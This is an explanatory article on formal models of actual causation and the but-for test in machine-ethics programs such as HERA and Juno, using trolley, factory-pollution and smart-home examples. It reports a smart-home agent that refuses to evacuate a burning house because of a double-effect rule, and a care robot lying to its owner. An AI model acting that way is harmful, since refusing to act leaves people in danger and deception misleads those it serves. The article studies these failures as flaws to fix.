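# Formal models of actual causation in computational ethics and their use in machine judgements of blame

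## Background on causes, causal models and blame

Computational ethics is a branch of artificial intelligence research that puts moral principles into a form a computer can apply. Its programs take a description of a situation and return a verdict, such as whether an action is permissible or who is to blame for a harm. Actual causation, studied in philosophy, law and computer science, is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about. It matters to computational ethics because a verdict about blame for a harm presupposes a judgement about who or what caused it.

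Moral principles differ in how explicitly they rely on causes. Consequentialist principles evaluate an action by its consequences, so a program that applies one must first work out which later events the action caused. Principles of duty can depend on causes too. The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, forbids an action if a bad effect is the means to a good one, and whether it is a means depends on what caused what.

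Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) write in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* that most programs in the field had no mechanism for establishing causal links. They use the trolley problem to illustrate two shortcuts that programmers took instead. In that thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which diverts it onto a side track where it will kill one man. Some programmers made the man's death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which treats the act as equivalent to shooting him. Others had the program compare the world before and after the action, and attribute every change to the action. If a hitman shoots the man on the side track before the trolley turns, a program of the second kind will wrongly attribute his death to the person at the lever. This mistake rarely appears in thought experiments with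 one agent and a certain outcome, but it becomes hard to avoid once several agents can act at the same time.

### Particular causes and general laws

Blame requires a claim about actual causation, such as "smoking caused this man's cancer", rather than a general claim such as "smoking causes cancer". The legal scholar Richard Wright explains the difference in *The Efficiency Theory of Causation and Responsibility* (1987). He describes a causal law as an abstract list of all the conditions that are together just sufficient for a type of result. For example, a blow of a certain force, delivered in a certain manner to a box of a certain construction, flattens the box. In an actual instance of causation, every condition on the list and the result must be present on one particular occasion.

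People seldom know the full list of conditions, so they rely on generalisations such as "hitting someone on the nose often makes it bleed". To conclude that "this punch caused this nosebleed", they have to infer that the unlisted conditions also held: the punch was hard enough, the nose was fragile enough, and nothing else was about to cause a nosebleed just before the punch landed. Wright adds that courts therefore want other plausible explanations ruled out, as well as proof that someone's conduct made an injury more likely. Likewise, a program can't establish which factory cut off a village's water on a given day from statistics on what factories usually do to rivers. It also needs a description of the case itself.

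### Causal models

Such a description often takes the form of a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that give each variable's value in terms of the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a girl named Suzy, who has a rock in her hand and a window in front of her. Let Throw be 1 if she throws and 0 if she does not. Let Window be 1 if the window shatters and 0 if it stays whole. With nobody else around, one equation is enough:

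Window := Throw

The sign := means that the value on the right determines the value on the left, and not the reverse. Throw has no such equation because its value depends on factors outside the model, in this case whatever led Suzy to throw or not. The values of these factors are called the context. If Suzy throws in a given context, Throw is 1 and so Window is 1; otherwise both are 0. As long as the equations are not circular, the context determines the value of every variable.

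An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual equation and leaving all the others in force. In the context where Suzy throws, intervening to set Throw to 0 gives Window = 0, which is the model's version of "if Suzy had not thrown, the window would have stayed whole". Setting Window to 0 instead, as if someone had put a steel shutter over the glass, leaves Throw at 1, because shielding a window does not stop Suzy from throwing. The equation is causal because it works only from Throw to Window, whereas an ordinary algebraic equation works equally well in both directions.

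Longer chains behave in the same way. In the encyclopedia's model of a gas grill, the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, and how well the meat cooks depends on the flame. With the gas on high, the meat comes out well done. If an intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays on high, because the intervention changes only what depends on the flame.

Causal models treat an agent's choice as a variable like any other. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) model the trolley problem with a variable A, which is 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 if not. The equation Five := 1 − A determines whether the five people on the main track die, and One := A determines whether the person on the side track dies (the names Five and One replace the paper's symbols). They write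 [A ← 0] in front of a statement to mean that the statement would hold if an intervention set A to 0. In their model, [A ← 0](Five = 1) is true, which means that the five die if the agent does not pull the lever.

A causal model does not by itself identify the actual cause of an event. If Suzy has a companion, Billy, who also holds a rock but does not throw it, the equation becomes Window := Throw or Billy. Billy is in the equation because his throw would have broken the window, but this does not mean that anything he did helped to break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a model contains only the causal structure of the case. Finding the actual cause takes a further criterion, which combines the equations with the variables' actual values.

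### The but-for test

The most familiar criterion is the but-for test, which lawyers also call *sine qua non* or *conditio sine qua non*. It says that an act caused an outcome only if the outcome would not have happened without the act. In a causal model, an act passes the test if the act and the outcome both occur in the actual context, and setting the act's variable to some other value would prevent the outcome while all other variables still follow their equations. Suzy's throw passes because the window would not have broken if she hadn't thrown. Billy's standing still does not pass, since the window would have broken even if he had thrown.

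According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in the tort law and criminal law of English-speaking countries. (Tort law deals with private wrongs and compensation for them.) The test is appealing because people who assess blame care whether the accused made a difference, and it isolates exactly that. *Counterfactuals for causal responsibility in legal contexts* (Andreas, Armgardt and Günther, 2022) likewise describes counterfactual reasoning as well established among legal scholars and practitioners. Judges sometimes come close to describing an intervention. In a 2020 ruling on job discrimination, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the test directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in the National Law Review's *'But-For' Causation Under Bostock*).

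How a court defines causation can determine a defendant's sentence. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Burrage v. United States* (2014), Joshua Banka had died after a long drug binge that included heroin bought from Marcus Burrage. A federal statute imposed a minimum of twenty years in prison if death "results from" the use of a drug supplied by the defendant. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, although one thought his death would have been much less likely. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and Burrage received a twenty-year sentence. The Supreme Court reversed the decision. It read "results from" as requiring but-for causation, and evidence that the heroin had raised the risk of death did not meet that requirement.

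The opinion illustrates the test with baseball. If a team wins 1–0 on a home run by its first batter, the win resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be odd to say that the win resulted from that home run. In the 1–0 game, skilful pitching and the league's decision to schedule the match were also necessary for the win, and the Court called them causes too, so the test does not single out one cause. *Actual Causation & Responsibility*, a Utrecht University web page, gives an example closer to the subject of blame. One person drops a plastic bottle by a river, a waste collector walks past it, and the bottle washes into the water. If either had behaved differently, the river would have stayed clean, so both are but-for causes.

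The Court declined to decide what should happen when several causes would each have been enough to kill. Banka's case did not raise the problem, because no one had shown that the heroin alone would have been enough to kill him.

### From causing a harm to being liable for it

But-for causes are plentiful, and few of them deserve blame. Nobody accuses the league's schedulers of beating the home team. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, separated the causal part of a court's work from the rest by dividing the inquiry into three stages, which he restated in 1987:

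1. Wrongful conduct. Did the defendant act wrongfully, for instance by intending injury, by being negligent or by creating an extreme hazard?
2. Factual causation. Did the wrongful aspect of that conduct contribute to the injury?
3. Policy limits on liability, which lawyers discuss under the heading of "proximate cause". Does some principle excuse the defendant even though the wrongful conduct contributed to the injury?

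Wright holds that only the question of factual causation is about causes, and that the others are about norms. He blames much of the confusion on the phrase "the cause", which usually means "the responsible cause", whereas "a cause" usually means a contributor. The economist Robert Cooter had cited the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail, and had called it absurd to say that the missing nail caused the downfall. Wright replied that this is absurd only if the question is who or what should be held responsible for the downfall. If the question is what contributed to it, he argued, it would be absurd to deny that the missing nail did, since the kingdom would have survived with the nail in place.

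There is an old dispute over whether the policy stage is really free of causal fact. In the English case of *Regina v. Blaue*, a stabbing victim died after refusing medical treatment on religious grounds, and the question was whether her attacker had legally caused her death. One camp treats such questions as descriptive, with objective answers, while the other, as *Proximate Cause Explained* recounts, regards them as disguised judgements about responsibility. For a programmer, the dispute matters mainly as a warning that a causal test may be sound even when it returns an unwelcome answer in such a case, and that the fault may lie in using it as a policy limit.

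To cause a harm is to contribute to it as a matter of fact, and to be responsible for it is to have to answer for it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat moral responsibility as a combination of causation, blameworthiness and intention, where blameworthiness depends on what the agent believed before acting and how burdensome the alternatives would have been. Liability is a legal consequence, such as a duty to pay. In practice, some of these can be present without others. A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless, an insurer pays for fires it had no part in, and a would-be murderer who misses is blameworthy although he has caused no injury.

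### The two factories

An example from Sarmiento and colleagues combines all of these ideas and will be the standard case from here on. A village takes its drinking water from a river, and its water plant can clean that water only while pollution stays below a threshold. Two factories stand upstream. One makes connected speakers for an online shop, and the other makes life-saving medicines. Neither can start production without discharging waste. The medicine factory's waste normally goes through its own treatment plant and does no damage, but that plant has been out of order since the beginning of the month. Untreated waste from either factory alone would raise pollution to the threshold and leave the village without water. Automated agents manage production at both factories.

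Let S be 1 if the speaker factory discharges, M be 1 if the medicine factory discharges, and T be 1 if the medicine factory's treatment plant is broken. Harm is 1 if the village loses its water. Then:

Harm := S or (M and T)

Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible combinations. The village loses its water in five of them: the four in which the speaker factory discharges, and the one in which only the medicine factory discharges and its treatment plant is broken.

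The story has two versions. In the simultaneous version, both factories start production at the same moment and pollution rises to twice the threshold. In the speaker-first version, the speaker factory starts alone and its waste raises pollution in the lake above the village to the threshold. A few hours later the medicine factory starts up, and pollution doubles. Both are cases of overdetermination, meaning that without the act in question, another factor would have been enough to cause the harm. The two versions are indistinguishable in the equation because S, M, T and Harm are all 1 in both, and the equation does not represent the order of events, which most people would consider important.

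Other facts in the story bear on blame but don't change the equation. Speakers are a comfort, while medicines keep patients alive. One factory might have a permit for its discharge while the other has none. The speaker factory might employ half the village, and the medicine factory hardly anyone. In Wright's scheme, the permit belongs to the stage on wrongful conduct. The scheme also makes the causal question about the medicine factory more precise, because the wrongful aspect of its conduct is presumably starting production with a broken treatment plant, rather than making medicines.

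That refinement gives some support to Broadbent's (2009) objection, in *Fact and Law in the Causal Inquiry*, that what counts as a factual cause is already partly a legal question. He proposes instead a contrastive account of causation, on which one event rather than some alternative causes an outcome. The alternative matters in the factories example because setting M to 0 could stand for never making the medicines or for waiting until the repair is done, and these are very different things to ask of a factory with patients to supply. Once the modeller has chosen the variables and their values, the causal question has a definite answer, but norms may well have guided that choice.

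### Assessing responsibility and bearing it

Sarmiento and colleagues use "agent" for technical objects that take in information from their surroundings and act to change them, and they warn against confusing this with the philosophical sense. Saying that the medicine factory's automated agent caused the harm in the story therefore does not imply that the software deserves blame.

To be competent at assessing responsibility, a machine would need to take the facts of a case and reach a sound verdict on who caused what and how much blame each party deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have this competence in mind when they write that AI agents will need some way to evaluate moral responsibility. Sarmiento and colleagues also have it in mind, and their aim is an ethical supervisor that sits inside an automated agent and checks its actions against moral rules.

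A machine can bear responsibility only if it is the sort of thing that people can properly blame or that a court can order to pay. Causing harm is not enough. When a dog bites someone, for example, its owner pays. An older (2005) version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* notes that the law has long recognised damage done by animals, motor vehicles and fires, but holds only human beings and juristic persons, such as companies, legally responsible.

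The ability to judge who caused a harm does not determine who can be held responsible for it. A driver too confused to work out who caused a pile-up may still be liable for it, and a program that analysed the pile-up perfectly would not become a candidate for punishment by doing so. The formal definitions do not settle who can be held responsible either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of blameworthiness needs an agent with a set of possible actions, probabilities and utilities, and the software at the medicine factory could supply all of these. The calculation would yield a number for the software as readily as for a human manager, but would leave open whether the software, its operator or the factory's owner should be held responsible for what happened to the village's water.

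## How ethical reasoning programs use the but-for test

A program without a causal test needs another way to connect the lever to the deaths. Limarga and colleagues and Bonnemains and colleagues wrote the deaths directly into the effects of pulling the lever and of doing nothing. Sarmiento and colleagues cite both groups for this shortcut, the first of the two. If such a program applies a rule against intrinsically bad acts, both options break the rule, because each includes a killing among its effects. Pulling the lever only moves the trolley onto another track, and whether anyone dies depends on who is standing there, so this result comes from how the programmer described the acts.

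The other shortcut, comparing the world before and after the action, leads a program to blame the person at the lever even when the hitman has already shot the man. To avoid both errors, Sarmiento and colleagues would give the lever an effect only on the trolley's movement, and model separately what a moving trolley does to people in its way. The death is then several steps from the act, so the program needs a way to decide whether the act led to it.

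### How HERA tests for causes

In their survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) describe 48 machines with some ethical theory built in. Few projects in the field test for causes. Berreby and colleagues trace chains of events without checking what would have happened otherwise. The software library HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents) does check this. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) introduced it in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* and used it in a robot called IMMANUEL, which explains its verdicts aloud. The library contains several moral principles, so a robot can pause or consult a person when the principles conflict.

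A HERA model consists of true-or-false variables joined by equations. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, give the example of someone who wants to read in the dark. Pressing the light switch is an action. Whether the bulb is broken is a background fact, which the situation fixes. The light's being on and the person's being able to read are consequences, and each has an equation:

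LightOn := Press and not BulbBroken

CanRead := LightOn

The program sets the action and the background facts, works out the consequences that depend only on these, and then works out those that depend on earlier consequences. Depending on the moral principle, the modeller also supplies utilities (numbers for how good or bad each action and consequence is) and a list of what the agent intends.

Lindner and Bentzen define a but-for cause with two conditions. In a model M where the agent has chosen option w, a fact y is an actual but-for cause of φ if:

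M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ

M{¬y}, w ⊨ ¬φ

The sign ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model. The first line requires that y and φ both happen. The second requires that φ not happen when an intervention makes y false. If the reader had not pressed the switch, the light would have stayed off and the book unreadable, so pressing the switch is a but-for cause of being able to read. The definition applies only to single facts, not to combinations of them.

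This corrects the mistake about the hitman. Suppose the equation for the man's death is OneDies := Pull or Shot, and Shot is true. If Pull is made false, the man still dies, so pulling the lever did not kill him. But Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the definition does not handle preemption.

### Double effect

HERA's version of the principle of double effect permits an action if it meets five conditions:

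1. The action itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The consequences that the action causes are good on balance.

The fourth condition uses the but-for test to check whether one consequence causes another, and the fifth uses it to decide which consequences to count. In the trolley model of Lindner and colleagues, pulling the lever is neutral in itself. The agent intends the survival of the five, which is worth +5, and the death of the one man is worth −1. To check the fourth condition, the program sets the man's death to false while leaving the lever pulled. The trolley still goes down the side track and the five still live, so his death was not a means of saving them. The total is +4, and the principle permits pulling the lever.

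In another example, a care robot lies to its elderly owner, Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless it can get him to exercise. He believes the lie, which motivates him to exercise, and he becomes healthy. The false belief has a value of −1 and his health has a value of +5. Without the false belief, he would not have been motivated, would not have exercised and would not have become healthy. The principle therefore forbids the lie, because something bad was a means to something good.

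The third example is a boat that will sink under its load unless the crew throw the biggest passenger overboard. HERA permits this, which may surprise readers who expect double effect to protect people from being sacrificed. Lindner and colleagues explain that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, because he would have drowned anyway. Even without that explanation, the crew's action would pass the fourth condition because of how the equations are written. In the model, the throw keeps the boat afloat and the death has no effect on it, so the boat would still float if the death were set to false. The verdict depends on treating the throw and the death as separate events, which a critic could reasonably reject.

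### Two readings of "merely as a means"

Immanuel Kant's second formulation of the categorical imperative requires treating people always as ends and never merely as means. Lindner and Bentzen formalise this by adding to the model the people who matter, the goals of each action, and whom each action and consequence benefits or harms. A person is an end of an action if at least one of its goals benefits them and none harms them. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also an end.

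It is less clear what makes someone a means, so they offer two definitions. Under Reading 1, a person is a means if the action causes something that affects them and that in turn causes one of the action's goals. Reading 2 requires only that the action cause something that affects them. Both readings use "cause" in the but-for sense.

Their trolley model has one action, pulling the lever. People 1 to 5 survive if the agent pulls it, and person 6 survives if the agent does not. The agent's goals are the survival of people 1 to 5. Under Reading 1, the program checks whether pulling the lever causes something that affects person 6 and that in turn causes one of these goals. Pulling the lever causes his death, which affects him, but the five would still survive if an intervention kept him alive with the lever pulled. His death is therefore not a but-for cause of their survival, and he is not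 a means. The five are technically means, because each one's survival is trivially a but-for cause of itself, but they are also ends. Reading 1 therefore permits pulling the lever.

Under Reading 2, person 6 is a means simply because pulling the lever caused his death. None of the goals benefits him, so he is not an end, and the action is impermissible.

Both readings use the same causal facts and differ only in how many causal links make a person a means. Lindner and Bentzen consider Reading 1 closer to ordinary usage and Reading 2 perhaps closer to what some people expect of a Kantian, and they leave the choice to the modeller. Neither reading forbids all harm. If Bob has his leg amputated to survive, the amputation harms him and is a means to the goal, but he is also an end because the goal is his own survival.

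### Principles that need no causal test

HERA's utilitarian principle adds up the utilities of everything that would be true under each option and permits the option with the highest total. In the trolley case, pulling the lever totals +4 and leaving it totals −4. The Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates, where one option dominates another if it is better in some respect and worse in none. It permits either choice in the trolley case, because under each choice someone dies who would live under the other. On the boat it forbids doing nothing, because the biggest passenger dies either way and acting would save the other three.

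Both principles use the equations to predict what each option leads to, but neither requires an intervention on a consequence. Although they depend only on outcomes, they also avoid the error about the hitman, because they compare the options with each other rather than the world before and after the action. A man who is already dead counts the same under every option. Neither principle tests whether the agent caused his death, so both can be used to choose an action but are of little help in assigning blame.

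The three principles can lead to three different choices in the same situation. In a poster, *Moral Permissibility of Actions in Smart Home Systems*, Bentzen, Lindner and colleagues (2018) imagine a house run by HERA shortly before Christmas, where a mother has not yet wrapped her presents. They assume that a video game would keep her child quiet but that playing it is bad for the child. The utilitarian choice is to switch the game on, because the mother will then watch her favourite television show, which has a higher utility than wrapping. The Kantian choice is to switch it on and remind her about the presents, because the child benefits from them. Double effect permits neither, because both use something bad for the child to obtain something good, so the house should do nothing.

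### The smart home that would not evacuate

Doing nothing is a more serious matter when the house is on fire. Juno is a reimplementation of HERA inside a framework for checking software agents, and Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* what happened when it ran a smart home on the principle of double effect. It is night, and the system can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A simplified version of the model has these equations:

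LightsOn := SwitchOnLights

CanSee := LightsOn or Daylight

LeaveHouse := AttemptEvacuation and CanSee

Safe := LeaveHouse or not Danger

Safety is worth +10. The lights being on is worth −1, to represent the use of resources.

The sensible option is to switch on the lights and order the evacuation, for a total value of +9. But the fourth condition forbids any option in which something bad is a means to something good. To test for this, the program intervenes to make LightsOn false. Nobody can then see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. The lights are therefore a but-for cause of safety, and because their value is negative, the option is ruled out. The other actions also fail, since an evacuation in the dark gets nobody out and switching on the lights alone yields −1. When no action is permissible, Juno defaults to doing nothing.

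This case has the same structure as the lie to Mr Smith, with something worth −1 in the middle of a chain that ends in something good. The but-for test gives the correct causal answer in both cases; here, people do escape because the lights are on. The problem is that the model scores a small electricity bill and a deception on the same scale, and the fourth condition forbids using anything with a negative value as a means, however small that value is.

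Dennis and Fisher report that Juno's developers could not agree on a satisfactory resolution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a consequence of the lights being on. The model would then add ElectricityUsed := LightsOn, move the −1 to the new variable and leave the lights at zero. If an intervention makes ElectricityUsed false, the lights stay on and everyone still gets out, so the use of electricity counts as a side effect.

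The repair also removes a second fault in the simplified model, which lists LightsOn as an intended consequence of switching on the lights and so violates the second condition too. A third fault remains, which is that the agent intends nothing good. The only intended consequence of the evacuation attempt is that people leave the house, and the model assigns no positive value to leaving. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, an earlier paper on Juno by Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, offers a way around this. The user names the system's overall goals, such as safety, and the program counts one as a goal of an action whenever the action is a but-for cause of it.

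Moving a negative value from an event to one of its effects is risky as a general policy. Someone who wanted the care robot to lie could add a variable for the wrong done to Mr Smith, make it depend on his false belief, and move the −1 from the belief to the new variable. The false belief would then be neutral, the wrong would be a side effect, and the lie would pass all five conditions. The but-for test cannot distinguish honest from dishonest uses of this device. Before any causal reasoning starts, the modeller has to make a moral judgement about which events are bad in themselves and which merely have bad results.

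Small changes to the numbers can matter just as much. *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, a set of slides by Dennis, also gives leaving the house a value of −1. If that value still applied during a fire, leaving would be a bad means to safety, and the principle of double effect would forbid evacuation even in daylight. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues avoid this by resetting the value to zero when there is a fire.

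Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people concerned is not enough, because each line of the model looks reasonable and many readers would not notice the result. They recommend testing the finished system on scenarios with a known right answer, for example by checking that it evacuates in every fire, whatever the time of day. The earlier Juno paper did this with a model checker, a program that searches all possible runs of a system, and proved that the house would always attempt to evacuate in a fire. But that proof covered the utilitarian and Kantian agents, and its example already assigned the negative utility to electricity consumption instead of to the lights. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, raises a related concern about HERA, that a person must build the causal model in advance and the agent cannot revise it when circumstances change.

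### Removing things instead of changing facts

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) automates the same doctrine using a logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. The system can therefore prove statements about intention, whereas HERA reads them from a list. The conditions resemble HERA's: the action is not forbidden, its net benefit exceeds a set threshold, the agent intends some good effect and no bad one, and no harmful effect is a means to a good one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also state that the agent must prefer not to have been in the situation, but they leave this condition unformalised because it requires difficult counterfactual reasoning.

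The programs differ mainly in how they test whether something is a means to an effect. HERA makes a fact false and keeps everything else in the model. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove the objects involved in the fact, deleting every statement that mentions them, and ask whether the good effect still follows. If a stone hits a window and the window breaks, removing the stone leaves the window whole, so the stone's flight was a means to the breakage. In the trolley case, the five still survive when the man on the side track is removed, so the test does not count his death as a means to saving them.

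The method is crude when the two effects share an object. Suppose someone hits a window with a bat. The test removes both the bat and the window, so the window can't break, regardless of what the bat did. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition far from perfect, but good enough to simulate scenarios that psychologists have used on human subjects. This test would also make the smart home case harder to fix. If the electricity cost is a fact about the lights, the test removes the lights and leaves everyone in the dark, so the cost still counts as a means to safety even after Dennis and Fisher's repair.

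### From single actions to plans

A robot usually carries out a sequence of actions, and judging each one separately can mislead. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends the but-for test to whole plans. Suppose a plan includes switching on an electric light and lighting a candle to make an object visible. Illuminating the room is a means to that goal, but deleting this effect from just one of the actions leaves the object visible, because the other still lights the room. The test identifies the illumination as a means only when the effect is deleted from both actions.

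Lindner and colleagues count a fact as a means to a goal if there is some subset of the plan's actions such that removing the fact from their effects makes the goal fail. They consider subsets because deleting every occurrence of an effect doesn't work for a switch that toggles a lamp. If a plan includes pressing the switch twice, the lamp ends in the same state when both presses are deleted, and only deleting one makes a difference.

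An ethical reasoning program can apply the but-for test to a trolley case by deleting a harm from the plan's effects and checking whether the five people on the track still survive. In the lever case, the agent diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one man. The five survive even with his death deleted, so double effect permits the plan. In the footbridge case, the agent pushes a big man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. If the program deletes the effect that he lies dead on the track, the trolley hits the five. His death was therefore a means, and double effect forbids the push. A stricter do-no-harm principle skips whole actions instead of deleting effects, and forbids a plan if skipping some of them would have avoided a harm. It forbids both pulling the lever and pushing the man.

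Checking subsets takes a lot of computation, because ten actions have 1,024 subsets and each further action doubles the number. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for double effect is co-NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. Checking a plan against utilitarianism needs no causal test, but computer scientists believe that it is harder still. It is PSPACE-complete, because the program has to compare the plan's result with the best state that any plan could reach.

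The search through subsets catches some causes that a single deletion misses, and Lindner and colleagues criticise Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's treatment of planning for overlooking such combinations. But the search deletes effects only from the agent's own actions. If somebody else lit the candle, the object would stay visible whatever the program deleted, so by this test the electric light would not count as a means of seeing it.

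## Why the but-for test fails when several causes would each suffice

One factory's waste can hide the effect of another's, just as somebody else's candle hides what an electric light adds to a bright room. In the factories example, S, M and T are all 1 in this equation:

Harm := S or (M and T)

If we set S to 0 to test the speaker factory, M and T are still 1, so Harm is still 1 and the village still loses its water. Setting M to 0, or setting T to 0 by repairing the treatment plant, makes no difference either, because S alone is enough. By the but-for test, then, nothing in the model caused the loss, even though the village would have kept its water if both factories had stayed shut.

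The but-for test gives the same wrong answer in both versions of the story. In the simultaneous version, the two discharges cause the harm together, so Sarmiento and colleagues count both factories as causes. In the speaker-first version, they count only the speaker factory, because its waste had already deprived the village of water when the medicine factory started up. They take this distinction from Wright, who divided overdetermined causation into duplicative causation, in which both sufficient factors take effect together, and preemption, in which one takes effect and prevents the other from doing so.

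The but-for test can identify some of these causes if the outcome is described more exactly. If the speaker factory had stayed shut in the speaker-first version, the village would have had water for a few more hours, so the speaker factory is a but-for cause of the shortage during those hours. Andreas and colleagues separate outcomes in a similar way in a case of two arsonists, only one of whom uses an accelerant. That arsonist is a but-for cause of the total destruction of the house, but either fire alone would have damaged the interior, so that damage is still overdetermined. In the simultaneous version of the factories story, specifying the time of the shortage doesn't help. Both factories are but-for causes of pollution reaching twice the threshold, but the villagers are complaining that they have no water, and they would have had none at half that level.

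### A permission that depends on other polluters

An ethical verdict can change when the but-for test misses a cause. Suppose the speaker factory's automated agent runs HERA with Reading 2 of the Kantian principle, under which a person is a means if the action causes something that affects them. The action is discharging (S), and M and T are true background facts. The villagers are affected only through Harm, and the agent's goal is to produce speakers, which benefits the customers.

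The program sets S to false to test whether the discharge causes the harm. Harm stays true, so by this test the discharge is not a cause. Nothing that the action causes affects the villagers, so they do not count as a means. Since the principle protects only people whom the action treats as a means, it permits the discharge.

Now suppose the medicine factory's treatment plant is working, so that T is false. Making S false now makes Harm false. The villagers therefore count as a means, and since none of the agent's goals benefits them, the principle forbids the discharge. The principle thus permits the speaker factory to ruin the village's water only when someone else is ruining it too. Double effect goes wrong in a similar way. HERA's version requires the consequences that an action causes to be good on balance, but it does not count the loss of the water when both factories pollute.

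Oddly, the verdict also depends on what the agent knows, because Lindner and Bentzen intend their models to represent what an agent considers possible. An agent that hasn't heard about the broken treatment plant will set T to false and find its own discharge forbidden, while a better-informed agent will find the same discharge permitted.

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that their definition does not handle preemption, and they attribute this to its restriction to single facts. In their example, an agent shoots someone who took poison a minute earlier and is about to die. The shot is not a but-for cause of the death, but the disjunction "the agent shot him or he was poisoned" is one. Similarly, "S or M" is a but-for cause of the village's loss, because making it false shuts both factories. This is some progress, but nobody can blame a disjunction, and we still cannot tell from it whether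 one factory or both did the damage. Lindner and Bentzen kept the simpler definition because it was adequate for their examples.

### Choosing an act and judging one

The error may look harmless because the village loses its water whatever the speaker factory does, so closing the factory would help nobody. A defender of HERA could argue that an agent choosing its next act needs to know only what difference the act will make, which the but-for test measures.

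This is right for an agent that cares only about outcomes and faces facts that nobody can now change. If the medicine factory's waste is already in the lake and will stay there, halting speaker production loses the speakers without helping anyone. But a utilitarian program can work this out by comparing the total for each option, without a causal test. The Kantian principle and double effect instead use causation to establish how the agent is treating the people its action affects. It is far from obvious that the people running a factory show the villagers proper regard just because a second factory is also poisoning them.

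The defence also fails when agents choose at the same moment. Suppose both factories' agents run HERA with Reading 2 and each assumes the other will discharge. Each then concludes that its own discharge causes no harm, both start production, and the village loses its water. If each had assumed the other would stay shut, both would have found their own discharge forbidden and the village would have kept its water. Either assumption comes true if both agents make it, and the but-for test gives them no reason to prefer one to the other. Sarmiento and colleagues complain that ethical reasoning programs avoid such cases by leaving out simultaneous actions, which excludes many situations a real agent may face.

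Judging an act afterwards is harder still, because those who acted can use the but-for test as an excuse. Andreas and colleagues imagine an eleven-member company board that receives early reports that a product is toxic. The members have a legal duty to halt sales, which requires only a simple majority, but nine of them vote to continue, and customers fall ill. If any one of the nine had voted the other way, the result would still have been eight to three in favour of continuing, so each can plead that their own vote made no difference. Andreas and colleagues consider this excuse unacceptable, and it is hard to disagree, since accepting it would mean that members of a large enough majority could never be to blame for what they voted for.

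Their remedy is to test acts in groups. An act is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual events that meets two conditions:

1. If none of the events in the set had happened, the outcome would not have happened.
2. If only some of them had been missing, the outcome would still have happened.

On the board, any four of the nine votes form such a set. If four of the nine had switched, six of the eleven members would have voted to stop, but three switches would have left a majority of six to five for continuing. Each of the nine belongs to at least one set of four, so each vote is a cause. The second condition excludes bystanders. Without it, someone could add a homeowner who was sitting in the backyard to the set of arsonists, which would make sitting there a cause of the fire.

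For the factories, the set containing S and M passes, since the village keeps its water if both are 0 and loses it if only one is. The test therefore correctly counts both factories as causes in the simultaneous version. But the same set also passes in the speaker-first version, where the medicine factory's waste arrived after the damage was done. Andreas and colleagues concede in a footnote that their test finds the genuine cause but wrongly counts the preempted one too. To separate the two, a test needs some information about how each act led to the harm.

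### Comparing four runs

*Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) supplies that information by modelling the world as a series of states. Each state is a list of the facts that hold at one time, and events lead from one state to the next. An event can occur only if the current state satisfies its preconditions. A plan specifies which events to attempt at each step, so a program can delete an event from the plan and simulate what happens without it.

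The program checks whether two acts overdetermine an outcome by comparing four runs: one with both acts, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. The acts overdetermine the outcome if it occurs in every run except the one with neither act. The but-for test compares only the actual run, which has both acts, with the run that lacks the act being tested. When the acts overdetermine the outcome, it occurs in both of these runs, so the test never identifies either act as a cause.

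The comparison works only if the model can remove each act without having to add another event in its place. This condition fails when a driver at a junction must turn either left or right, because removing the right turn means adding a left turn. Sarmiento and colleagues set such cases aside, and suggest that a plan that ranks the alternatives could handle them.

Detecting overdetermination takes little computation. Checking one pair of acts takes four runs, so the computing time grows in proportion to the number of time steps. The number of runs needed to check every pair grows with the square of the number of events. For example, a log of 100 events over 50 time steps contains 4,950 pairs, and checking them all takes about 5,000 runs, or some 250,000 simulated steps, which a computer can complete almost at once.

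The computation described above covers only pairs of events. On the eleven-member board, no pair of votes overdetermines the decision, because the decision survives if any two members switch. Sarmiento and colleagues propose removing other events first, until some pair does overdetermine the outcome. With two of the nine majority votes switched, the count is seven to four, and the decision would survive either of two further switches but not both. This method requires finding the right events to remove, and the number of possible sets doubles with each additional event.

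### Six kinds of overdetermination

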